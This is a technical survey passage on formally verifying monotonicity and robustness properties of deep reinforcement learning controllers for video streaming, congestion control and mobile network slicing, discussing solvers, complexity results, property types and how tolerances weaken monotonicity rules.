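# Formal verification of monotonicity and robustness in deep reinforcement learning policies for specialised control tasks

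## Learned controllers and the question a verifier answers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program obeys a stated rule on every input it could receive. Engineers first developed it for conventional software and hardware, and researchers have since extended it to neural networks, where it works best on small ones. Computer networking has many small neural networks that each learn one control task by trial and error, such as choosing the quality of the next few seconds of a video or setting how fast a computer sends data. A person cannot tell from the thousands of numerical weights in such a neural network how it will react to an unusual input.

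Engineers often know which reactions would be wrong. For example, if the measured connection speed goes up, the video quality should not go down. A rule like this, about the direction of a change, is a monotonicity property. A robustness property requires that a slight change in a measurement not make the decision jump from one extreme to the other. In *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) expressed both rules mathematically for networks of this kind and checked one of them with a solver. In a larger study, *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) examined three controllers with a tool called diffRL.

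### From reward to fixed function

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step t it observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, the sum of all future rewards, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) describes a video controller trained in a simulator that covers 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes. Its reward reflects picture quality, interruptions and the smoothness of playback. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) presents Aurora, a congestion controller trained with the reward 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 ×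 loss. This formula has no term for how the action should change when an input changes, so training may produce a monotone network but does not have to.

Training sets the network's weights, and the resulting policy is a fixed function from observed inputs to an action. The controller is the whole running system around the policy, including the code that takes the measurements and applies the action. Each number in the input is a feature. The features pass through layers of neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A neuron is active when x is positive, and ReLU leaves the value unchanged. It is inactive when x is negative, and ReLU outputs zero.

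*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the arithmetic of a neural network with a toy example that has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The first layer computes ReLU(a + 2b + 1) and ReLU(−5a + b + 2). For a = b = 1 these equal 4 and 0, so the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. The second layer maps (4, 0) to (0, 9), and the output neuron maps that to −18.

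A policy that picks from a list of actions has one output neuron per action, and the raw score at each is a logit. During training, the agent usually converts the logits to probabilities with softmax and samples an action from them, which lets it explore. In deployment, it commonly takes the action with the highest logit, the argmax. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so a verifier can leave it out for such a deterministic policy.

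The actions in these problems are mostly numbers on a scale, such as bitrates or amounts of resource, so one action can be lower than another and a change in action can be large or small. The logits vary continuously with the input, but because the policy takes their argmax, a tiny shift in two nearly equal logits can move the decision from one end of the scale to the other. Policies with continuous actions have no argmax. Their output neurons give the parameters of a probability distribution, typically its mean, and the controller draws the action from that distribution.

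### Three controllers

Pensieve picks the bitrate of the next video segment, which is typically four seconds long. The version in the diffRL study has 25 inputs: the bitrate of the previous segment, the measured throughput for each of the last eight segments, the download times of those eight, the buffered playback time, the number of segments left, and six entries for the available bitrates. Its six logits correspond to bitrates of 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kilobits per second, for resolutions from 240p to 1440p.

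CMARS, which Zangooei and colleagues developed themselves, decides how many radio resource blocks (units of transmission capacity) a slice of a mobile network receives. A slice serves a group of users with similar needs, and the operator promises each slice a level of service. The 19 inputs to CMARS, each scaled to between 0 and 1, describe recent breaches of the promised service, the signal quality of users in each slice, the blocks available, and the demand from other slices. The output layer has 15 or 30 logits, one per allocation level.

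Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data. It observes three statistics: the latency gradient (whether delays are growing or shrinking), the latency ratio (current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far) and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Jay and colleagues found that a history of two steps worked about as well as one of ten. The diffRL study uses three steps, which makes 9 inputs, and inverts the packet ratio, dividing acknowledged packets by sent ones. A rising ratio is therefore a bad sign in the original but a good sign in the later version, so any rule about the direction of Aurora's response has to account for which ratio is used.

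Aurora's single output is the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, from which the controller draws an action a. A positive a multiplies the sending rate by 1 + αa, and a negative a divides it by 1 − αa. With the original setting α = 0.025, an action of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%. Even if the mean satisfies a rule, individual actions may not. With a mean of 0.25, for example, about 31% of draws are negative. The original network used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth activation function that many verifiers cannot handle, so the diffRL study examined a retrained version with ReLUs that performs comparably.

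All three networks are small because experts choose their input features, such as the current delay divided by the lowest delay. An image classifier, by contrast, needs many layers to extract useful features from raw pixels. Eliyahu and colleagues counted 48 neurons in the original Aurora and 384 in Pensieve, at a time when verifiers could handle tens of thousands at most. The networks in the diffRL study are somewhat larger but still modest. CMARS has two or three layers of 32 neurons, and Pensieve has versions with 27,142 and 103,174 parameters. The networks also choose from short lists of actions, since each additional action requires more training data.

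### The query and its three answers

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. The solver must determine whether any input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. By convention, Q describes the forbidden output. Suppose Pensieve should never pick 4300 kilobits per second when the buffer is nearly empty and throughput is low. P then restricts the buffer and throughput features to suitable intervals, and Q consists of five inequalities requiring the logit for 4300 to be at least as high as each of the others.

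If the solver finds such an input, it returns it as a counterexample. In the toy network above, an engineer might want the output to always be positive. The query allows any input and forbids outputs of zero or less, and a = b = 1 is a counterexample because it gives −18. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the rule holds everywhere in the region that P describes. Solvers often report these outcomes as SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which can confuse newcomers because SAT means that the rule can be broken. The diffRL study calls them unsafe and safe. If the solver doesn't settle a query within the study's 600-second time limit, the result is unknown, which is not evidence either way.

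A query of this form concerns one decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and describes it as the most mature branch of the field. Step-wise verification leaves out the environment, so it misses any harm that builds up over many decisions.

Testing cannot show that a controller is safe for every input, but it reveals far more than a proof does about how well the controller performs. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second and found that it worked well on links of up to 128 megabits per second. Their tests also showed that Aurora did poorly on links with a delay of 1 millisecond, because real packet processing adds timing noise of about that size, which the simulator lacked. But each test covers only the inputs that occur in it. Trying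 ten values for each of Pensieve's 25 features would take 10²⁵ evaluations, or more than 300 million years at a billion per second, and would still leave the values in between unchecked.

A verifier is sound if its verdicts are correct, so that "safe" means no counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Some fast methods are sound but incomplete. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the question is whether its output can exceed 1.5. Each term can be as high as 1, so a method that bounds the terms separately shows only that the output is at most 2 and cannot rule out outputs above 1.5. Splitting the range at zero shows that the output never exceeds 1, because one of the terms is zero on each side.

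Marzari and colleagues list the solver Marabou as sound and complete, several tools based on coarser bounds as sound only, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN as complete only when it runs with exhaustive splitting or an exact linear solver. Completeness guarantees an answer only given unlimited time, so even a complete solver can return "unknown" when it reaches its time limit.

### Why the problem is hard

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Fixing which neurons are active makes every remaining equation linear, and standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, so the smaller CMARS network, which has 64 ReLUs, allows up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

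Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found gaps in the proof. The 2017 argument for membership in NP relied on guessing an input and running it through the network, but did not show that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which takes one bit per neuron, and then solve the remaining linear program. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

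The other half of the proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to hold. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these expressions is the number of satisfied clauses, so determining whether it can reach the number of clauses in the list solves the puzzle. Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the 2017 method for excluding those values failed for some of them. The repaired version uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1.

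In a later version of the work, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give reasons to doubt that controllers with few inputs, like Aurora with its nine, are an easy special case. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n hidden neurons splits its input space into regions on which it is linear. Going through these regions one by one takes time of the order of n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, which is exponential in both the number of inputs and the number of layers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case.

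These results concern the worst case, and real queries are often easier. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. That is far too many to try every pattern, but the solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. The toy network shows one way this can happen. Its second neuron computes ReLU(−5a + b + 2). If the query restricts a to between 0.9 and 1 and b to between 0 and 1, the sum inside is never above −1.5, so the neuron is always inactive and the solver can replace it with zero. If a can range from 0 to 1, the neuron can be in either state, and the solver may have to examine both.

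## What can be stated about a policy's behaviour

A solver can check only the rules people write for it. Rules for a policy differ most in whether they cover a single input, a region of inputs, two related inputs, a whole viewing session or a random disturbance. This choice determines how much a proof covers and how much the rule's author must know beforehand.

### Kinds of rules

In the formulas below, x is the policy's input, π(x) is the action that the policy selects, and ∀ means "for all".

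A point property concerns one input x₀ that a person has picked, along with its close surroundings:

∀s with |sᵢ| ≤ ε: π(x₀ + s) = π(x₀)

The vector s holds a small change for each feature, and ε limits the size of each change. Suppose Pensieve selects 1850 kilobits per second when the buffer holds 12 seconds of video and throughput has been steady. The formula requires it to select the same bitrate at every input within ε of this input.

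A region property gives a set X of inputs and a set A of allowed actions:

∀x ∈ X: π(x) ∈ A

For example, X might contain all inputs with less than 4 seconds of buffered video and slow recent downloads, and A might contain only the lowest bitrate. Zangooei and colleagues group such rules with point properties because a person still has to specify the conditions and the right action.

For a region property, a tool can also compute the set of all inputs in X that lead to a forbidden action, which shows where a policy fails and how often. This takes much more computation than finding one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues report that computing the set exactly for an aircraft collision-avoidance task took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method found about 90% of the set in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

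A symbolic property compares the policy's actions at two related inputs, wherever in the operational range the pair lies:

∀x ∈ X, ∀s ∈ S: π(x) and π(x + s) satisfy a given relation

The rule that a faster connection should not lower the video quality is a monotonicity property. It does not specify a bitrate, so it can be stated without knowing which bitrate is correct.

A trajectory property covers a sequence of decisions. If x₀ is the state at the start, xₜ the state after t decisions and B a set of bad states, the rule is:

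∀x₀ ∈ X₀, ∀t ≥ 0: xₜ ∉ B

B might contain the states in which the buffer runs empty during playback. Whether that happens depends on the network connection as well as the policy, so a proof also needs a model of the connection.

A probabilistic property tolerates rare failures. If x₀ is an input with a nearly empty buffer and s is random measurement noise, a rule might be:

Pr[π(x₀ + s) = 4300] ≤ 0.001

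Pensieve could then choose its highest bitrate for at most one in every thousand noisy readings. Marzari and colleagues note that early methods for such rules relied on restrictive assumptions about the noise. A guarantee based on those assumptions no longer holds if the real noise is different.

### Early checks of chosen situations

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented Verily in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019) and described it as the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Verily searches for a sequence of up to k states in which each state can follow from the one before and at least one is bad. It can miss violations that take more than k states to appear, but the published counterexamples needed only k = 2, a single step between two states.

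The properties for Pensieve cover situations in which the right action seemed obvious. When one segment remains, the buffer is quite full and recent high-quality segments arrived quickly, Pensieve should choose the highest bitrate. When the buffer holds less than 4 seconds and recent low-quality segments arrived slowly, it should choose the lowest.

These are region properties, but Verily could not check the whole region at once because throughput multiplied by download time must equal the segment's size, and the underlying solver, Marabou, could not express a product of two inputs. The evaluation therefore used 160 queries for each rule, with download times fixed in each query and throughput varying within a realistic range.

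Pensieve broke both rules. In 55 of the counterexamples for good conditions, it chose the lowest bitrate instead of the highest. That rule covers only the last segment of a video, so the viewer would see a few seconds of poor picture if it were violated. The finding matters more as evidence that a policy can perform well on average and still make plainly wrong decisions.

DeepRM, which schedules jobs on shared cloud computers, failed three of its four rules. It met the rule that a single large job should be scheduled when the computers are idle. But with half the resources free and five small jobs waiting, it could schedule nothing, and with no resources free it could still try to schedule a job. Kazak and colleagues traced some of the bad decisions to inputs that seemed irrelevant to scheduling and were used only to visualise the system. Changing these inputs alone could trigger a bad decision.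 The team also cautioned that some of the systems it tested include checks that override the neural network, so a faulty output may never take effect.

The third system was Custard, a congestion controller by Jay and colleagues. The question was whether Custard could get stuck at a low sending rate on a link it had to itself. The requirement that it not get stuck is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen, whereas a safety property requires that something bad never happens.

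The query was for an input with a constant sending rate, no losses and constant latency that would make the network leave the rate unchanged. The next input would then be identical, so Custard would stay at that rate forever. After retraining the network with ReLUs, the team proved in about a minute that no such input exists. The proof does not rule out a cycle in which Custard alternates between two low rates. Finding such a cycle would require a larger k.

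In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), Dethise, Canini and Narodytska measured how much an attacker would have to alter Pensieve's inputs to change its decision. They translated the network into linear constraints for an optimisation solver. Starting from a chosen input, they then searched for the smallest ε at which moving each feature by up to ε times its full range could change the decision.

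They did this for two inputs. The first was an artificial case with constant throughput and an average buffer level. The second came from test data, and the network gave several bitrates a high probability. An attacker who could alter every feature needed ε = 0.081 for the first input and 0.042 for the second. An attacker who could alter only the buffer level needed much larger changes, 0.335 and 0.140.

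Dethise and colleagues also tested the effect of a missing measurement by letting that feature take any value in its range. Wrong throughput values could change the decision in both cases, but wrong segment sizes had no effect in either. Pensieve would make the same choice even if its inputs showed the 750-kilobit version of a segment to be as large as the 4300-kilobit version. This is good for reliability, but it also means that in these two situations Pensieve does not use information that ought to matter.

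Earlier studies had noticed from recorded sessions that Pensieve rarely chose the bitrate of 1200 kilobits per second. In their most far-reaching result, Dethise and colleagues proved that this bitrate never has the highest logit when the last four throughput measurements are all 1200, whatever the values of the other features. The controller still chose it occasionally because it sampled its actions, but a deterministic version would never choose it under these conditions, even though the measured throughput matches that bitrate exactly.

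UINT, a framework that Huang, Lin and colleagues published in 2023, is also part of this early work. According to Zangooei and colleagues, it checks robustness around concrete input-output pairs.

### The limits of choosing points

Checks around chosen inputs cover very little of the input space. In the steady case, the proof by Dethise and colleagues covers a box that extends 8.1% of each feature's range in either direction. With 25 features, all treated as continuous, the box makes up at most 0.162²⁵ of the space, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The problem is somewhat smaller than this fraction suggests, because most of the remaining space is combinations that never occur, such as high throughput with long download times for small segments. But even if only a tiny share of the space is realistic, a few boxes will miss most of that share.

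The proof about 1200 kilobits per second covers far more because it leaves most features free. However, the team knew to ask about that bitrate only because others had already noticed it was missing.

A second difficulty is that someone has to know which inputs to check and what the policy should do for each. In supervised learning, a labelled dataset supplies many correct answers. For example, an image of a cat should still be classified as a cat after a slight change in brightness. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, because the best action is unknown before training.

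Experts can fill this gap in extreme situations, which is why Kazak and colleagues chose very good and very bad connections. Experts have much less to guide them when the buffer is half full and throughput fluctuates. For the borderline decision that Dethise and colleagues examined, the solver could determine how easily the decision would change, but not whether it was right.

### Comparing two decisions

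Symbolic properties avoid the need for a correct answer by comparing the policy with itself. Zangooei and colleagues write them in a general form:

∀x ∈ X, ∀s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ determine which features may change, in which direction and by how much. The function f turns the two actions into a number, and the tolerance d is the highest number the rule allows. Monotonicity and robustness differ only in the bounds and in f, which measures a change in the wrong direction for monotonicity and in either direction for robustness.

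Suppose Pensieve's six bitrates are numbered 1 to 6, and f is the number of levels by which the bitrate drops. The change s can only raise throughput and leaves all other inputs the same. If Pensieve chooses 1850 kilobits per second (level 4) at x and 750 (level 2) at x + s, then f equals 2. This violates the rule if d is 1 but not if d is 2.

A robustness rule for the whole input range must tolerate some change in output between neighbouring inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that if all neighbouring inputs must lead to the same output, the output has to be the same everywhere, because small steps can connect any two inputs in the range. With features scaled from 0 to 1, a hundred steps of 0.01 lead from one end to the other. If no step may change the action, the action must be the same at both ends.

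Comparing two decisions also changes what counts as a counterexample. For a region property, a counterexample is a single input at which the policy does something forbidden. For a symbolic property, it is a pair of decisions that together break the rule, though neither is wrong by itself. For example, 750 and 1850 kilobits per second may both be sensible choices, but choosing the lower bitrate on the faster connection is not. Computer scientists call a rule that relates several runs of the same program a hyperproperty.

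A standard query concerns a single run of one network. Boetius and Leue showed how to express hyperproperties in this form by building a larger network around the original. An input network generates the inputs to compare. For the throughput rule, it could take Pensieve's 25 features plus a number s between 0 and ε, and output both the original features and a version with s added to the throughput. Two identical copies of the policy network process these two inputs, and an output network combines the results into a single number that is zero or more exactly when the rule holds. If the policy has one continuous output and the rule allows a difference of d, that number is d − |y₁ − y₂|, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two copies.

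The verifier now checks whether the output of the combined network can be negative, which is an ordinary query. The translation is exact because the researcher constructs the input and output networks by hand instead of training them. ReLUs can compute the operations these networks need. For example, max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and |a| = max(a, −a). Maxima and minima can also express comparisons between logits, so the method extends to policies that choose from a list of actions.

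The output network can also receive the two inputs, so a rule can make the permitted change in output depend on the size of the change in input. The translation at least doubles the number of ReLUs in the network. Boetius and Leue did not test their method in experiments, but the diffRL study later used the same idea of joining two copies of a policy.

Monotonicity must be specified carefully. As printed, Boetius and Leue's formula requires one feature to be at least as high in the second input as in the first, but does not require the other features to be equal. A network could satisfy it only if its output depended on no other feature, because if two inputs had the same value for the chosen feature, neither output could be higher than the other, so the two outputs would have to be identical. A verifier using this formula would therefore report violations in reasonable networks.

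### Other comparisons

The general form is not limited to a policy's reaction to a single feature. Zangooei and colleagues suggest comparing a policy π with a trusted baseline π′ on the same input:

∀x ∈ X: |π(x) − π′(x)| ≤ d

For video streaming, the baseline could be a simple algorithm that sets the bitrate according to the buffer level. A counterexample is a situation in which the two policies make very different choices. An engineer can inspect that situation for a fault, though there may not be one, since the network is trained to outperform such algorithms.

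A rule can also let several features change together. For example, a congestion controller should slow down if packet loss and latency both rise. For Pensieve, this would often be more realistic, since a segment of a given size downloads faster at higher throughput. A rule that raises throughput but leaves download time unchanged compares two inputs that cannot both describe the same segment. Letting download time fall as well would help, but the exact relation is that segment size equals throughput times download time, and Verily could not express the product of two inputs.

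Some policies see a history of measurements. If a controller's last few bandwidth readings rose steadily until the latest one dipped, an engineer might not want to count ignoring the dip as a violation. Zangooei and colleagues therefore use linear constraints to exclude such histories from X.

Without such constraints, X may include histories that never occur in practice. A rule proved for all of X still holds for the realistic histories, but the check can also return counterexamples that no user would encounter. An engineer then has to narrow the ranges and run the check again.

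### What the rules leave out

A policy that always chooses 1200 kilobits per second satisfies every monotonicity and robustness rule. Its action never changes, so it can't move in the wrong direction or jump. Yet it would cause constant interruptions on a slow connection and leave most of a fast one unused. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the rules are useful as safety checks on policies that already earn high rewards in training.

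The problem extends beyond constant policies. If a policy satisfies both rules, so does a version that always chooses one level lower, stopping at the lowest. Symbolic properties restrict how the action changes from one input to another, but not how high it is. Region properties can partly restrict how high the action is. The two that Kazak and colleagues wrote for Pensieve exclude every constant policy, because one requires the highest bitrate and the other requires the lowest. Checking both types of property would determine the action in a few clear situations and restrict how it varies between them.

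### Where the rules come from

Experts wrote all the rules in the diffRL study. For a monotonicity rule, they had to choose a feature, the expected direction, the slack and the tolerance, which takes knowledge of networking but not of the neural network. Region properties are harder to write by hand because each covers only a small part of the input space, and two groups have tried to generate them automatically.

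*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives rules from the older algorithms that neural networks are meant to replace. Its tool, SpecTRA, divides the input space into small boxes and keeps those in which it has enough observations of every older algorithm. It discards boxes in which the algorithms together use every possible action, because a rule that allows every action gives no guidance. It then merges neighbouring boxes into larger ones and allows any action that one of the algorithms took there.

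For Pensieve, SpecTRA used two older bitrate algorithms to produce 30 rules in less than 30 seconds. One rule allows only the two lowest bitrates when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and each of the last three downloads took between roughly 3 and 9 seconds. Another forbids only the lowest bitrate when the buffer holds 10.9 to 12.3 seconds and downloads took moderately long. Experts would be unlikely to write down such intermediate cases.

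SpecTRA's rules covered 96% of the inputs that one older algorithm received on network recordings SpecTRA had not used, and 59% of those the other received. The hand-written rules of Eliyahu and colleagues, which Chaudhary and colleagues adapted to single decisions, covered 1% and 7% respectively. Rules from a 2023 verification competition covered none.

The advantage largely disappears on the inputs that Pensieve encounters. For three versions of Pensieve, SpecTRA's rules covered 13% to 26% of these inputs and the hand-written rules covered 13% to 25%. This is likely because Pensieve's choices lead to different buffer levels and download times than those of the older algorithms. One of the older algorithms also broke SpecTRA's rules on 13% of the inputs they covered, even though its behaviour helped define them. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore recommend treating the rules as guidance.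 A neural network that breaks one may have made a mistake or found a better strategy.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates rules from labelled data by training a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by the value of one feature at a time. Each final branch corresponds to a box of inputs, and the labels in that box determine the allowed output.

A typical hand-written rule for predicting mobile network throughput was that if the last four values rose steadily, the next should continue the trend. Such rules were right for 90% of the data points they covered, but they left most of the data uncovered. AutoSpec's rules covered nearly all the data and were right 72% of the time, so an engineer who used them to check a network would get many false alarms.

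AutoSpec also provides a statistical guarantee for each rule. With 50,000 data points, the true accuracy is at most about 0.55 percentage points below the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. However, when measuring accuracy, Jin and colleagues count every data point outside a rule's box as correct, so a rule whose box contains 1% of the data would score at least 99% even if it were wrong about every point in the box.

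The guarantee also assumes that future inputs resemble the data, but a reinforcement-learning policy's actions affect its future inputs. None of AutoSpec's four test tasks involved such a policy, and the method needs labels, which reinforcement learning lacks.

For monotonicity, Zangooei and colleagues propose examining how a trained policy responds to recorded inputs. If its action almost always rises with a feature, software could suggest a rule that it must always do so, and a solver could then search for exceptions. This would save experts some work and needs no labels. But the suggested rules would reflect what the policy already does, so if training had taught it to respond to a feature in the wrong direction throughout, the software would propose the wrong rule and the policy would pass the check.

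## Monotonicity

It is easy to get the sign wrong when writing a monotonicity rule as a formula. The slack and tolerance together determine how strict the rule is.

### The definition and its sign

Take two inputs, x and x + s, that differ only in feature i. The second has the higher value, so 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε, and sⱼ = 0 for every other feature j. The policy is increasing in feature i if its action at x + s is at least as high as its action at x. "Increasing" here includes staying the same. The quantity to limit is the drop, π(x) − π(x + s), which is positive when the action falls. With a tolerance of d, the rule is:

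∀x ∈ X, 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε: π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d

If the action should fall as the feature rises, the two terms swap places and the rule limits π(x + s) − π(x).

Suppose Pensieve chooses level 5 at x and level 2 at x + s, where throughput is higher. The drop is 3, which violates the rule if the tolerance d is 2. Subtracting in the opposite order gives −3, which is below any tolerance, so a formula written that way would miss this violation and report large, sensible rises as violations.

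The April 2026 preprint of the diffRL study contains this mistake. Zangooei and colleagues describe an increasing policy in words, but their formula for it is f(y, z) = z − y, where y is the action at x and z is the action at x + s. Read literally, it describes a decreasing policy. This looks like a slip of notation that did not affect the checks, because the pairs of Pensieve actions they forbid are all falls in bitrate. Their formula for Aurora subtracts in the right order. The 2023 workshop paper had the right sign. It required the action to be at least as high after any increase in the feature, with no tolerance.

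The diffRL study sets the tolerance d to 3 for Pensieve and describes a violation as a fall of more than d levels. Yet its six forbidden pairs include falls of exactly three levels, such as from 720p to 240p, and only three pairs of Pensieve's six levels are more than three apart. The pair counts for CMARS, 28 with 15 allocation levels and 105 with 30, also fit only if a change of exactly d counts as a violation. The largest permitted change was therefore two levels for Pensieve, seven for CMARS with 15 levels, and fifteen for CMARS with 30. The formulas below use these limits.

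### Six rules for three controllers

The diffRL study uses two monotonicity rules for each controller, all with ε = 0.01. For Aurora, m(x) is the mean that the network outputs.

| Rule | Controller | Change from x to x + s | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity utilisation | Pensieve | Measured throughput rises | π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ 2 |
| Rebuffering avoidance | Pensieve | Buffer level rises | π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ 2 |
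| Contention-aware allocation | CMARS | Demand from other slices rises | π(x + s) − π(x) ≤ 7 or 15 |
| Channel compensation | CMARS | Signal quality falls | π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ 7 or 15 |
| Ack-driven capacity utilisation | Aurora | Share of packets acknowledged rises | Not both m(x) ≥ 0.25 and m(x + s) ≤ −0.25 |
| Latency-aware capacity utilisation | Aurora | Latency ratio falls | Not both m(x) ≥ 0.25 and m(x + s) ≤ −0.25 |

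Capacity utilisation is the rule that a faster connection should not lower the video quality. Rebuffering avoidance is the rule that a player with little video in reserve should be more cautious than one with a full buffer, because it will stall if the connection slows. This second rule compares buffer levels and does not set a maximum bitrate for a nearly empty buffer.

For CMARS, slices compete for the same radio resources, so a slice should not receive more blocks when demand from other slices rises. Each block carries less data when signal quality is poor, so a slice should not receive fewer blocks when its signal worsens.

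The 2023 paper called the contention rule "Multiplexing Gain" and stated it in reverse, requiring that the allocation not fall when demand from other slices falls. Both versions compare the same pairs of inputs and differ only in which member they call x. They can disagree slightly at the edges of the operational range, where one member of a pair may lie outside X.

Aurora needs a different kind of rule because the controller draws its action at random around the mean. The threshold of 0.25 is half the standard deviation. If the two means are exactly 0.25 and −0.25, each draw has a 69% chance of having the same sign as its mean. Both do in 48% of cases if the draws are independent (Zangooei and colleagues give about 40%). If the mean were 0.25 both times, the draws would still go from positive to negative in 21% of cases.

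The Aurora rules concern the direction of the rate change and place little restriction on its size. With α = 0.025, a violation at the threshold turns a 0.6% increase in the rate into a 0.6% decrease. A fall in the mean from 1 to −0.2 is more than twice as large, but it passes because −0.2 does not reach the lower threshold. Zangooei and colleagues also describe the rule as a limit of 0.5 on m(x) − m(x + s) when m(x) is at least 0.25, but the two are not equivalent. A fall from 1 to 0.4 would exceed the limit even though Aurora would, on average, speed up in both cases.

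Using the original Aurora's packet ratio would change both the direction and the slack of the ack-driven rule. Raising the acknowledged share from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the ratio by about 0.012, whereas raising the share from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by about 0.039. The same ε therefore permits different changes in the two versions.

### How small steps add up

Even with a slack of 0.01, these rules apply to the whole range when there is no tolerance (d = 0), because small steps add up, as they do for a robustness rule that permits no change. With throughput scaled from 0 to 1, 50 steps of 0.01 lead from 0.30 to 0.80. If no step may lower the action, the action at 0.80 must be at least as high as at 0.30. The rule with a small slack is then equivalent to the 2023 rule, which allowed an increase of any size.

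The argument requires every intermediate input to belong to X, which is true when X is a box with an interval for each feature. It also applies when several features change. If CMARS never allocates more when any one of the three measures of other slices' demand rises alone, it never allocates more when all three rise together, because the combined change can be split into three single-feature changes.

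A tolerance breaks this chain. Consider a version of Pensieve that responds to throughput, with all other features fixed, as follows:

- up to 0.500, it chooses 4300 kilobits per second (level 6)
- from there to 0.511, it chooses 1850 (level 4)
- from there to 0.522, it chooses 750 (level 2)
- above 0.522, it chooses 300 (level 1).

Each of the two middle intervals is wider than 0.01, so no step of 0.01 can skip one. The largest drop in a single step is therefore two levels, so the policy passes. At throughputs of 0.495, 0.505, 0.515 and 0.525, the policy chooses levels 6, 4, 2 and 1. Picture quality falls from best to worst in three permitted steps and stays at its worst for all higher throughputs.

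If each step can lower the action by up to k levels, then n steps can lower it by up to n × k. Pensieve can cross its whole scale in three steps, and both sizes of CMARS can do so in two. With these tolerances, the rule limits how far the action can move in the wrong direction at each step, but not in total. A proof of capacity utilisation with a limit of two levels therefore rules out sudden collapses in quality but does not establish that quality rises with throughput.

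One remedy is to forbid every drop. This raises the number of forbidden pairs from 6 to 15 for Pensieve. For CMARS, the number rises from 28 to 105 with 15 levels, and from 105 to 435 with 30. Forbidding every drop also counts harmless dips as violations, such as a switch from 2850 to 1850 kilobits per second where the two logits are almost equal. Zangooei and colleagues included the tolerance to allow for such small, valid fluctuations. That is a good reason to permit a drop of one level, but a weaker reason to permit a change of 15 blocks out of 30.

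Another remedy is to keep the tolerance and extend the slack to the whole range. The rule would then require that no increase in throughput, however large, makes the viewer lose more than two levels. This is probably harder to prove, since the two inputs can be far apart and the solver has more combinations to consider.

### When the best action is monotone

A monotonicity rule is only useful if a good policy would satisfy it. Operations research has a well-known condition under which the best policy does. Let Q(x, a) be the total reward a controller can expect if it takes action a in state x and acts optimally from then on. The function has increasing differences if, for every higher state x′ > x and every higher action a′ > a:

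Q(x′, a′) − Q(x′, a) ≥ Q(x, a′) − Q(x, a)

Topkis's theorem states that if the benefit of choosing a higher action over a lower one does not shrink as the state rises, the best action does not decrease with the state. To see why, suppose a′ is the best action in state x, so switching to it from any lower action a brings no loss. In a higher state x′, the benefit of this switch is at least as large, so no lower action can beat a′ there. If several actions tie for best, the theorem guarantees only that we can choose among them in a way that does not decrease with the state.

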